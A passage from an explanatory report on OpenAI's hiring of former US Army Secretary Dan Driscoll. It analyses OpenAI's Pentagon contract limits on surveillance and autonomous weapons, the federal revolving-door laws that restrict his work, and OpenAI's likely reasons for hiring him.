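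The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called such terms "weasel words". It doubted that a ban on intentional surveillance would change much, because the government has long maintained that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, while targeting foreigners.

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, gave the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberately" tracking any of them. Laperruque also pointed out that the government counts only the collection of data as surveillance, not later searches through it. That distinction matters because AI models are good at searching data.

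When Altman announced the amendment, before these criticisms appeared, he said OpenAI had wanted to make the protection of Americans "especially clear", including for commercial data. OpenAI also relies on existing law, its own safety software and its cleared staff. Mulligan wrote that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data on a large scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) contradicted her, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the Defense Department and other government agencies collecting such data. Her mistake makes the company's reliance on existing law less reassuring.

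The July principles better address Laperruque's point about searches because they cover the analysis of data as well as its collection. OpenAI also refuses to help governments infer sensitive traits about people in order to disadvantage them, punish people for exercising their rights, or fabricate evidence. The principles protect people in any country from their own government, while the contract protects only Americans.

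But the general ban in the principles covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so it might allow a large programme that has a legal basis and some limits. Neither text's ban on domestic surveillance covers American spying on people abroad, which could matter to the allies Driscoll is supposed to advise.

### Decisions about individuals

The contract bars OpenAI's models from making high-stakes decisions only if existing rules already reserve those decisions for a human. If no rule required an official to approve a particular kind of detention, this clause would not require approval either.

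The July principles apply even when no other rule requires human approval. OpenAI will not support AI that decides by itself, or triggers a decision, on matters such as whether to detain someone, change their legal status or refuse them essential services. People must use appropriate judgment in such cases and answer for the result. Software could therefore collect evidence against a suspect, but not decide on its own that the evidence justifies an arrest.

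Only part of this rule was new. In a written reply to Amnesty International in June, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as national security without appropriate human review. It also listed war crimes, genocide and torture among the illegal activities it already prohibited. The July text extends the category of illegal activities to include using AI to get around elections, audits and other checks on a government's power.

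### Weapons and "appropriate human judgment"

OpenAI's July principles reject systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" only if they lack appropriate human authorization and limits set by people. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the principles bar the military from using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but they contain no such flat ban. The phrase comes from the post introducing the principles, in which OpenAI recalled its February restrictions.

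According to the principles, appropriate human judgment requires people to make informed decisions about what type of target a system may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints. It "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

OpenAI's test closely resembles the Pentagon's. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive cited in the contract, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither text defines "appropriate". The US government has called it "a flexible term", according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A ship's gun may need to stop an incoming missile within seconds, while officers planning to bomb a building may have days.

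That is a sensible reason for flexibility, but flexibility makes a breach very hard to prove. OpenAI has now adopted much the same standard as the directive, which Human Rights Watch (2023) judged an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

OpenAI does respond to one common criticism, that a person may approve an AI system's choices without really examining them. Laperruque cited Lavender, an Israeli target-generating system whose users spent less than a minute reviewing each target and described themselves as a "stamp of approval". In its July principles, OpenAI requires judgment that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and acknowledges that reviewers may defer to the software or lack time to check it. In April, OpenAI's Sasha Baker said that keeping people in charge would take a "workforce transformation", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI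 national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

OpenAI does not rule out targeting, but it promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of it or perform critical targeting functions. Software that ranks enemy tanks for a strike would clearly qualify. Reviewers are to consider the system's role in targeting, how close that role is to the use of force, and whether people can manage the system effectively.

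Intelligence reports are a harder case because writing one may seem remote from the use of force, but a commander can act on it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, CNN reported in September that the US military had nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of an inaccurate report written by AI. Forlini did not say which company's model was involved.

OpenAI also declines to separate offence from defence, because the same operation, such as destroying a missile launcher just before it fires, can count as either depending on its purpose and context. The principles therefore permit attacks as well as protection, as long as the other limits hold. They would also permit cyberattacks, and the Pentagon's directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons.

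### A drone that chooses its own tanks

Suppose an operator orders a group of drones to attack one model of enemy tank within a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for the next two hours. The software then selects and attacks individual tanks without further approval from the operator.

Under the Pentagon's directive, this is an autonomous weapon because the operator chose a type of tank. If he had chosen a particular formation of tanks, the drones would be only semi-autonomous. The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve such a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

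The February red line, read plainly, rules out using OpenAI's models to direct these drones, but the contract clause might not. The clause applies only where law or policy "requires human control", and the directive requires appropriate judgment rather than human approval of each attack. Once the senior officials had approved the drones, the Pentagon could argue that the clause no longer applied.

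By choosing the target type, area and duration, the operator has already made the main decisions OpenAI asks for in its July principles. The system would then face heightened scrutiny. Reviewers might ask whether the operator can call the drones back, and how often the software mistakes a bus or a friendly vehicle for the enemy tank. OpenAI could still refuse, but its principles would not require it to.

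The July principles are therefore looser than the red line on this kind of weapon. OpenAI called its February restrictions "consistent with" the principles, which can be true if the Pentagon's contract is stricter than OpenAI's general policy. In that case, another government with a different contract might get software that the Pentagon can't have. But the contract wording OpenAI has published isn't an outright ban either.

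OpenAI also argued in February, on technical grounds, that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on the device itself and the Pentagon gets OpenAI's models only through the cloud. The Decoder, an AI news site, objected that a drone could get targeting decisions from a model on a distant server. Cloud-only access would therefore be a serious obstacle only against an enemy able to jam the connection. The July principles do not limit OpenAI to cloud deployment.

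Some cases are unclear even under the Pentagon's more detailed definitions. Just Security gave the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. OpenAI's test at least focuses on whether the operator set limits for that situation before launch.

OpenAI's technology has a narrower role in the only publicly known drone project of this kind involving the company. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two defence companies competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. People familiar with the plan said OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons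 or have authority over targets.

### Who applies the rules

OpenAI promises "a set process" for reviewing government projects in its July principles but does not name who makes the final decision. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives. Broadband Breakfast reported in its headline that she was in charge of the company's limits on military AI, but its description of her job does not show that she can approve or refuse a contract. OpenAI's description of Driscoll's job mentions no formal role in the reviews.

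Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June. She told a conference in October that military targeting with AI "keeps me up at night", and that she had worried the company was hiring her for appearances. Since then, she said, she has brought in international experts to test the models with prompts about high-stakes situations, and engineers have adjusted the models in response. The work included the laws of war. This is the most concrete public example of the human rights staff changing OpenAI's products, but the account is Yager's own and concerns the models' answers rather than the choice of contracts.

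Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security but objected that OpenAI had not defined its guardrails well enough before announcing the Pentagon deal (Michigan Public, 2026). She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Decoder, 2026).

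OpenAI maintained that the contract preserved its red lines, but Altman largely accepted the criticism about haste, telling employees that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Before publishing the July principles, the company held listening sessions with staff and brought in David Kris, a former Justice Department national security official, for independent advice.

After deployment, OpenAI depends on its classifiers and security-cleared staff to detect forbidden uses. Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, CNBC reported. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. That would be a drastic response to a single improper request, and Anthropic's blacklisting showed that a dispute with the Pentagon can hurt a company.

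### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read little beyond the July principles and the contract extracts. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify its position only by releasing the contract. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

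Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the promised exclusion of the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies. Carson is not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But no outsider, including Carson, could check the clause. The contract's section on oversight remains blacked out, and OpenAI has not published how many military requests it has blocked or how many projects it has turned down.

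On August 18, OpenAI announced a one-year programme for the official bodies that oversee national security agencies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), the company will provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. The programme includes trials of tools for examining decisions made with AI.

If the military detained the wrong man, an inspector general could use such a tool to investigate why. Investigators could see what an officer asked the model, how it responded and which other programs it used. They might find that the model relied on an outdated address, or that the officer ignored a warning it gave. The oversight body would keep control of the evidence and findings. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible.

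This could be useful, since a small team can't read millions of AI exchanges by hand. The sum is close to the $5.5 million in known military commitments to OpenAI, although credits cost the company less than their face value. But the programme gives no one new powers to demand records, and only authorized officials will see the results. Part of the money will also go toward introducing the overseers to products from a company whose work they may have to examine.

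EFF argued that the public should not have to depend on a few executives and Pentagon officials to protect its liberties. OpenAI took a similar position in July, writing that the most important questions should go through "the democratic process." It said it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI but did not name a bill. That month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on one set of rules in Congress. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and the Pentagon could not rewrite it as it can its own directive.

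## What may a former Army Secretary legally do for OpenAI?

Federal law lets Driscoll work for OpenAI but limits whom he may contact on its behalf. Until September 2, 2027, he may not lobby anyone at the Pentagon for the company. For a year after that, he may not lobby the Pentagon's generals, admirals or political appointees. He may advise OpenAI's staff and meet allied officials from his first day, but for a year he may not help foreign governments influence US government decisions.

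Most of these limits come from 18 U.S.C. 207, a criminal statute dating from 1962. Under the statute, a former official may take a job with any employer, as the Office of Government Ethics explained in *18 U.S.C. § 207*, but there are restrictions on what he may do for that employer. Breaking them can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful.

### Contracts from his time in office

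The longest ban concerns a "particular matter", the legal term for a specific contract, case or decision rather than general policy. If Driscoll worked on one "personally and substantially", he may never try to influence a federal official about it on someone else's behalf. The ban extends to every federal department, agency and court, according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Approving a matter, rejecting it or giving advice on it all count as working on it.

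If Driscoll approved an Army contract with a drone maker and OpenAI later joined the project as a subcontractor, he could never ask the Army to extend that contract.

The matter must also have involved specific parties when he worked on it. His cancellation of the M10 Booker probably qualifies, because a manufacturer already held the contract. His July 2026 software directive probably doesn't, because it set a general rule for buying commercial products. The permanent ban would therefore not stop him from asking officials to keep the directive, even though OpenAI could benefit from it.

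A similar two-year ban covers matters he did not work on himself. It applies if a matter was pending under his official responsibility during his last year in office, and he knows or should know that it was. An Army secretary is responsible for the whole service, so a contract a depot was negotiating in March 2026 could be covered even if he never saw the papers. This ban ends on September 2, 2028.

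Both bans may have little effect on his work at first, since OpenAI has no known contract with the Army itself. They would matter more if the company joined Army projects that began under him.

### A year away from the whole Pentagon

During a cooling-off period, a former official may not contact their old department on behalf of others. For someone of Driscoll's rank, the period lasts one year after leaving office. The ban covers any matter on which he wants the department to act, including matters that arose after he left.

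Driscoll's cooling-off period covers the whole Pentagon. The Office of Government Ethics can treat an agency inside a department as separate, so a senior civil servant who leaves the Army may be free to lobby the Navy. But the statute denies this exception to everyone on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the government's top appointees, which includes the Secretary of the Army at level II.

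The lobbying ban extends beyond the Army, so it covers OpenAI's known military customers, which are outside the Army. If it had covered only the Army, Driscoll could have lobbied them from the start.

Driscoll would face a longer ban if he had been a cabinet secretary. Cabinet secretaries are at level I of the Executive Schedule, and their cooling-off period lasts two years and also covers contact with senior appointees in other departments.

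Driscoll's cooling-off period probably also covers the Justice Department, because the law includes any department where an official served during his last year, and he led the department's firearms bureau until April 2026. He would then have to avoid contacting the FBI as well as the firearms bureau on OpenAI's behalf. This could affect the company's business, since the approved users of its cyber models include law enforcement agencies.

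Trump can't simply excuse Driscoll from these rules, because the president can waive them only for people returning to a government-owned facility run by a contractor, such as a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Office of Government Ethics can waive the cooling-off period for some jobs, but not for those on the Executive Schedule.

There are a few exceptions. Driscoll may give sworn testimony, and he may provide purely scientific or technical information if he follows procedures that the department accepts. An explanation of how a model processes classified files might qualify, but a suggestion that the Pentagon buy the model would not.

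### Contacting officials and advising colleagues

The permanent, two-year and cooling-off bans all restrict "communications" and "appearances" intended to influence an official. The government's ethics regulations define both terms broadly. A message counts if Driscoll means the official to know it comes from him, even if a colleague delivers it. Sitting silently in a meeting can also count if he means his presence to influence the outcome. He therefore can't attend a sales meeting at the Pentagon this year, or ask a salesperson to mention his name there.

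But he may help the salesperson prepare. He could explain how the Army builds its budget, which office will make the decision and what objections a general is likely to raise. Ethics lawyers call this behind-the-scenes assistance, and these bans allow it even for a contract he handled himself. He must still protect classified information and any confidential details of competitors' bids.

OpenAI can thus use much of what Driscoll knows about the Pentagon immediately, while it has to wait to use his contacts there.

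Another part of section 207 restricts advice itself, and it might apply to his work on Ukraine. It covers officials who took part in a trade or treaty negotiation during their last year in office. For a year after leaving, they may not use certain confidential information from the talks to advise anyone about them.

Driscoll took Trump's peace plan to Kyiv in November 2025, less than ten months before he left office. The rule would apply only if the talks were about a treaty that needed the Senate's consent, and it is unclear whether a peace agreement would have taken that form. Even if it did, Driscoll could advise OpenAI on defending Ukraine's civilian networks, because that is a different subject from the peace talks.

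### The Pentagon lobbying ban

Section 1045 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2018 added a separate ban on lobbying. It lasts two years for the most senior generals and admirals and their "civilian equivalents". Congress did not clearly define those equivalents, as Inside Political Law (2018) pointed out. The Department of Defense later settled the question in its *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), which applies the two-year ban to every Senate-confirmed presidential appointee, so Driscoll's ban runs until September 2, 2028.

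The ban restricts contact with fewer people than the cooling-off period does. Inside the Pentagon, it covers generals, admirals and political appointees, but not career civil servants or lower-ranking officers. From September 2027, Driscoll could ask a colonel or a career contracting officer to consider an OpenAI product, but he would have to wait another year before asking a general or an undersecretary.

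Section 1045 also bars Driscoll from lobbying the president, the vice president, White House staff and senior appointees in other departments on matters, such as a contract or a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon is an identifiable party. A policy is not covered merely because it affects the Pentagon, so he could discuss national rules for AI companies with White House staff.

The ban also covers research and planning for lobbying, but only when the lobbying is aimed at people outside the Pentagon. Driscoll may therefore help a colleague prepare to lobby a Pentagon official about OpenAI's February agreement, but may not help prepare to lobby the White House about it.

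Congress later ordered a review of section 1045 and several related ethics rules. In March 2023, the Pentagon hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, to carry it out. Part of the institute's task was to examine how the rules conflict with other laws.

Some contacts do not count as lobbying under section 1045. Driscoll may submit a bid in reply to a public notice, answer an official's question in writing, or provide something an existing contract requires. After the cooling-off period ends, for instance, he could probably help give the briefings OpenAI owes the Pentagon on future models, but he could not use them to ask senior officials for a new contract.

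Congress set no penalty for breaking section 1045. Inspectors general can receive complaints, and officials may let a breach affect a purchase. The ban is therefore much weaker than the cooling-off period, which prosecutors can enforce.

Driscoll may lobby Congress for OpenAI immediately. Inside Political Law noted that Section 1045 does not prevent this, and the cooling-off period does not either. He could argue again for his flexible drone funding plan, on OpenAI's behalf, to the lawmakers who rejected parts of it. If lobbying took up at least a fifth of his work for OpenAI over three months, the company would normally have to name him in its public lobbying reports.

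### Foreign governments

OpenAI said the main focus of Driscoll's job is work with allies, so the rule on foreign governments may cause him the most trouble. For one year, he may not represent a foreign government before US officials or advise one with the intent to influence a US official's decision. Under this rule, US officials include the president, the vice president and members of Congress.

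Unlike the cooling-off period, this rule applies to behind-the-scenes advice. It does not stop Driscoll from helping Poland's cyber agency use OpenAI's models, because the Polish government makes that decision. Helping an ally becomes legally difficult when the ally needs something from the US government.

Suppose officials in Abu Dhabi want an American export licence for AI chips and ask Driscoll how to persuade the Commerce Department to grant it. He could not help them before September 2, 2027, even if he never spoke to anyone at Commerce. This could easily happen, because OpenAI already consults US export officials about its partnerships abroad.

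If OpenAI applied for the licence itself, Driscoll could advise the company's staff behind the scenes. But if OpenAI and Abu Dhabi prepared the application together, it would be hard to separate his advice to OpenAI from advice to the foreign government. He would be safest staying out of joint applications until the year is over.

It is less clear whether the rule covers NATO, because it applies to foreign governments and political parties, and NATO is an alliance of governments that includes the United States. Section 207 exempts work on behalf of international organizations to which the United States belongs if the Secretary of State certifies in advance that the work is in the national interest.

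American officers also attend many allied meetings. If Driscoll recommended OpenAI's tools to NATO with a US general in the room, he might be lobbying the Pentagon as well. That would depend largely on whether he was trying to get the American side to act.

### The ethics opinion and the pay ban

Section 847 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2008 requires some former officials to get advice before they accept payment from a contractor. It covers people who leave Executive Schedule jobs after working personally and substantially on a purchase worth more than $10 million, according to the text in Wifcon's *Requirements for Senior Department of Defense Officials Seeking Employment with Defense Contractors*. Driscoll almost certainly meets that test, because he cancelled the Booker, a far larger purchase.

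For two years after leaving office, a former Army Secretary must ask a Pentagon ethics counsellor for a written opinion before taking pay from a Pentagon contractor. He describes his old duties and the new job, and the counsellor has 30 days to explain which restrictions apply. The counsellor can't veto the job, and if the 30 days pass without an answer, the company may pay him anyway. OpenAI announced Driscoll's appointment two months after he left office, so he had time to complete the process, but whether he did is not publicly known.

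The contractor has to check that the official asked for the opinion. In May 2026, the Pentagon's procurement rules still required all its contracts to include a clause about this, according to DFARS's *203.171-4 Solicitation provision and contract clause* (2026). A company that ignores the clause can lose the contract or be barred from government work, according to FindLaw's *Requirements Relating to Compensation of Former DoD Officials* (2025).

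OpenAI is less certain to have agreed to this clause, because its two known military deals are "other transaction" agreements, which may leave it out. But section 847 itself applies to any "Department of Defense contractor" and does not define the term, so OpenAI would be taking a needless risk if it paid Driscoll without checking.

For one year, procurement law (41 U.S.C. 2104) bars a company from paying a former official who held certain purchasing jobs, such as programme manager, on a contract with that company worth more than $10 million. The ban also covers an official who personally decided to award the company a contract of that size or to approve payments above that amount.

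Nothing public suggests that this ban applies to Driscoll. OpenAI's $200 million agreement is well above the threshold, but he has no known role in it. He therefore appears free to accept a salary or shares from OpenAI now.

While still in office, officials must also stay out of matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Neither Driscoll nor OpenAI appears to have said when their talks began.

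### Six cases

The table applies the rules to six things OpenAI might ask Driscoll to do. It assumes that he did not work on the contract concerned and that it was not pending under him in his last year as secretary.

| Task | Until September 2, 2027 | From then until September 2, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning an Army buyer to recommend an OpenAI product | No | Yes, if the buyer is a career official or an officer below the rank of general |
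| Helping to draft a bid for a Pentagon contract | Yes, if he does not sign or present it | Yes, and he may sign a bid that answers a public notice |
| Meeting Polish officials about cyber defence | Yes, if he does not help them influence a US decision | Yes |
| Speaking to the White House | Not about a Pentagon contract; general AI policy is open with staff but uncertain with Trump or Vance | Not about a Pentagon contract; general AI policy is open |
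| Advising an ally on a request to Washington | No, if the advice is meant to influence the US decision | Usually, but section 1045 still limits lobbying on Pentagon matters |
| Training OpenAI staff | Yes, except to prepare them to lobby the White House about a Pentagon contract | The same |

After September 2, 2028, only the permanent ban remains, so Driscoll could call any general about any contract he had not personally worked on.

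It is unclear whether Driscoll may lobby the White House, because the statute is awkwardly written. The cooling-off rule counts the president and vice president among the officials a former official may not lobby. But it covers only officials of departments where he served, and Driscoll never worked in the White House. A cautious lawyer would tell him not to raise OpenAI's business with the president or vice president for a year, while a less cautious one might see no problem with discussing general policy.

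Driscoll is a close friend of Vance. The two may still have dinner and talk about politics, since the law restricts only what Driscoll says on behalf of someone else. But until September 2028, section 1045 would forbid him from using the dinner to ask Vance for help with OpenAI's Pentagon agreement.

### Promises beyond the law

Officials sometimes promise to do more than the law requires. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, regularly asks Pentagon nominees for pledges that last four years after they leave office. If Driscoll promised only not to lobby the Pentagon, he could still do the job OpenAI described, but a promise not to work for any Pentagon contractor would probably rule it out.

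No such pledge from Driscoll has come to light. In his opening remarks to the committee, transcribed in Rev's *Daniel Driscoll Confirmation Hearing*, he spoke about his family's military service and preparing soldiers for new kinds of war. Nominees are more likely to make promises about later work when answering senators' questions, in writing or in person, or in the ethics agreements they sign before confirmation, so Driscoll may still have made one. A pledge would carry less force than the statutes, since prosecutors could not charge him merely for breaking his word to a senator.

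Some presidents have required promises from all their appointees. In 2009 Barack Obama extended the one-year cooling-off period to two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*. He also barred his appointees from lobbying senior officials anywhere in the executive branch until his administration ended. Under the same terms, Driscoll could not have lobbied the White House for OpenAI on any subject until Trump left office in January 2029.

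Trump revoked Joe Biden's version of the ethics pledge on January 20, 2025, and does not appear to have replaced it. Driscoll therefore seems to face only the limits Congress set, plus any promises he made.

Neither OpenAI nor Driscoll appears to have said publicly how he will comply with these rules. The company could clear up much of the uncertainty by stating whether he obtained a written ethics opinion and whether he will stay out of its dealings with the Pentagon until September 2028.

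## Why did OpenAI want him, and what do critics fear?

OpenAI presented Driscoll as someone with military, government and business experience who could help the United States and its allies use AI for security. No inside account of the decision appears to be public, so any other explanation is an inference from his record and the company's interests. The best-supported explanation is that he would be useful in dealing with allied governments. There is less evidence that OpenAI wanted him as a way to reach his friend Vice President Vance, although that friendship could become valuable later.

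### Knowledge of Army purchasing

Driscoll is well placed to teach OpenAI's staff what armies need, because he signed the directive that sets the US Army's current rules for buying software. For example, he could tell engineers designing a maintenance tool to include plenty of adjustable settings, because the Army now prefers software it can adapt over software written specially for it. Anyone can read that in the directive, but Driscoll may also know which parts Army buyers follow and which they resist, which is harder to find out.

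OpenAI already employed people who knew the Pentagon well. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, was a senior Pentagon official for special operations under President Joe Biden, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Sasha Baker worked at the Defense Department and on the National Security Council. Driscoll's knowledge is more recent, and it covers the Army, which has no known contract with OpenAI.

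This explains why OpenAI might want someone from Driscoll's Army, but not why it wanted the secretary. A colonel with years of experience buying software would know the details better and probably cost less. But a former secretary also brings his rank and the contacts he made in office.

### Help with sales

Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology and analytics department at American University's business school, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was continuing a trend of recruiting prominent officials to build closer ties with Washington and do more business with federal agencies. He said the company was putting resources into defence because it saw high demand there.

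The trend is real. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the US military, and discussed the company's hiring of a security chief from Palantir in that context. But Lee's explanation is hard to test because almost any recruit from government would fit it.

Driscoll was a poor choice if OpenAI wanted new Pentagon contracts quickly, because the law bars him from lobbying the Pentagon for a year and its leaders for two. Someone who had left the Pentagon five years earlier could have lobbied generals from the first day.

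He can still help colleagues prepare bids, and he can already recommend OpenAI's products to foreign defence ministries. The Pentagon's known commitments to OpenAI are small, so any large reward would have to come from later contracts. Sales are therefore a plausible reason for hiring him if OpenAI was thinking several years ahead.

### Standing with allied governments

OpenAI said the job would focus on work with allies, and Driscoll has some relevant experience, having negotiated with Ukrainian and European officials within the past year. Meduza's *OpenAI hires Dan Driscoll, former US Army secretary* (2026) mentioned the Ukraine peace talks in its headline, which suggests that some readers abroad would remember him for those talks.

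The job also fits OpenAI's political plans. The day before the announcement, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, described a campaign the company would start after the midterm elections. Three of its four parts concerned data centres, economic opportunity and safeguards for powerful models. The fourth was to push for the United States to shape global standards with AI "built on democratic values". They did not mention Driscoll, but OpenAI gave him much the same task in its announcement.

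OpenAI already had people working with foreign governments. When it hired George Osborne, its chief operating officer said governments needed help understanding how AI fits into their economic strategy and services such as health care and education, Bloomberg reported. That job calls for someone who can talk to finance ministers, while Driscoll can talk to defence ministers and generals. Baker has been doing some of this work but never ran a military service.

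Allies' trust in him is less certain. In Kyiv he presented Trump's peace plan, which many Europeans thought too favourable to Russia. Officials may remember him as a capable negotiator, or they may associate him with that plan. He had also held national office for only eighteen months, and he no longer speaks for the United States. Even so, this explanation requires the fewest assumptions, because it matches the duties OpenAI published and the law allows him to do most of the work immediately.

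### Vance and the midterms

OpenAI announced the hire the day before the midterms. Semafor pointed out on November 3 that other companies had been hiring Democrats ahead of the vote, while OpenAI had hired a Republican. VandeHei and Allen noted that Meta, for example, was working to strengthen its ties with Democrats. They expected a Democratic House to be harsher on AI companies, especially those whose leaders were close to Trump. Democrats then won both chambers.

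That contrast holds less well for the year as a whole than for that week. In January OpenAI made Ann O'Leary its vice president of global policy. She was once chief of staff to California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). In September the company reportedly hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, to handle government outreach in the Northeast. She had been Amazon's top policy official in New York, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026).

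OpenAI had already hired Democrats, so adding Driscoll, a Republican with friends in the White House, looks more like an attempt at political balance than a bet that the polls are wrong.

OpenAI had some reason to want that balance. Katie Miller, a conservative activist married to Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, called the company "Woke AI" over O'Leary's appointment. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, replied that she was a long-time Republican and pointed to co-founder Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to Trump's side, The Decoder reported. In July a senior Pentagon official attacked Dean Ball's views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball had helped shape Trump's early AI policy, so hiring from the administration had not guaranteed OpenAI its goodwill.

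Driscoll's break with Hegseth considerably weakens the argument that he could give OpenAI access at the Pentagon. Hegseth has the final say over how the department uses OpenAI's models, and a recommendation from a man he regarded as a rival could even backfire. Stephen Miller, Hegseth's ally, is now the White House chief of staff. Trump denies planning to replace Hegseth, but if he does, Driscoll's position at the Pentagon could improve.

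The break matters much less to Vance, whose friendship with Driscoll began at Yale, long before either man worked with Hegseth. Nothing public suggests that the friendship ended with the resignation. But the law prevents Driscoll from asking Vance for help with Pentagon contracts until September 2028.

Vance may also want some distance from AI companies. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) called Vance's public position on AI a "half-skeptical act" and a model for other Republicans. A candidate who presents himself as a sceptic would gain little from being seen to do favours for OpenAI.

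Access makes more sense as a long-term reason. Most of Driscoll's legal restrictions will have expired by January 2029, when the next president takes office. If Vance were that president, OpenAI would employ a close friend of his who could speak to almost anyone in government. Driscoll might instead leave to join the new administration, where OpenAI would then have a former colleague. OpenAI could gain a lot from either outcome, though there is no evidence that anyone there reasoned this way.

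### OpenAI's other recruits from government

OpenAI has recruited from both parties and from abroad, for very different kinds of work.

| Person | Government background | Role at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the NSA and Cyber Command | Board director |
| Sasha Baker | Defense Department and National Security Council | Head of national security policy |
| Katrina Mulligan | Defense Department, special operations | Head of national security partnerships |
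| George Osborne | British finance minister | Head of OpenAI for Countries |
| Ann O'Leary | Chief of staff to California's governor | Vice president of global policy |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser under Trump | Head of Strategic Futures |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Board director |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior Counselor |

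Of the eight people on the list, Driscoll held the highest US office but appears to have the least authority at OpenAI. He is the only one whose published role doesn't include running a team, running a policy area or voting on the board.

OpenAI was already hiring former officials before Trump returned to office. It hired several from the Biden administration even as it expected a friendlier reception from the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration*. Two of them, Morgan Dwyer and Ben Schwartz, had worked on federal subsidies for chip factories. Former officials like them know how the government spends money on technology, whichever party is in power.

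Other AI companies also hire former government officials. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI in August 2026, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. Anthropic's recruits included Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council, and Joel Meyer, who set up an AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security. Thomas Puppi, a former Pentagon director of cyber plans, has the title "Senior Counselor" at Palantir.

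For these counts, the Revolving Door Project searched for people by employer and judged their seniority from their titles and the scope of their work, according to its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). It did not adjust for the size of each company, and it tracked only Biden's officials, so neither Ball nor Driscoll would appear. The figures show that hiring former officials is normal in the industry, but they don't establish which company has the most influence.

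Anthropic had fewer former Biden officials on the list than OpenAI but spent about 60 percent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. According to the same group, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million.

### What research has found

For a 2008 report, GAO matched Pentagon personnel records with tax data and found that 52 defence contractors employed 2,435 former Pentagon senior officials and purchasing officials in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 of them could have been working on contracts connected with their old offices, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. In 2021 GAO reported that 14 large contractors had employed 1,718 such former officials in 2019.

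These figures show that Driscoll's move is ordinary for the defence industry. But GAO only counted employees and did not measure whether they changed any government decision. The contractors it studied also did far more business with the Pentagon than OpenAI is known to do.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen estimated what political connections are worth to lobbyists who used to be congressional staff. They compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the politician they had worked for left Congress. When a lobbyist's former senator left, revenue fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year, and it fell more if the senator had been powerful. The sudden drop probably reflects the lost connection, because the lobbyist's skills and experience stayed the same.

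This is good evidence that clients pay for access, but it doesn't show that they got what they wanted. About three quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left, and some of that may have come from expertise and some from other connections.

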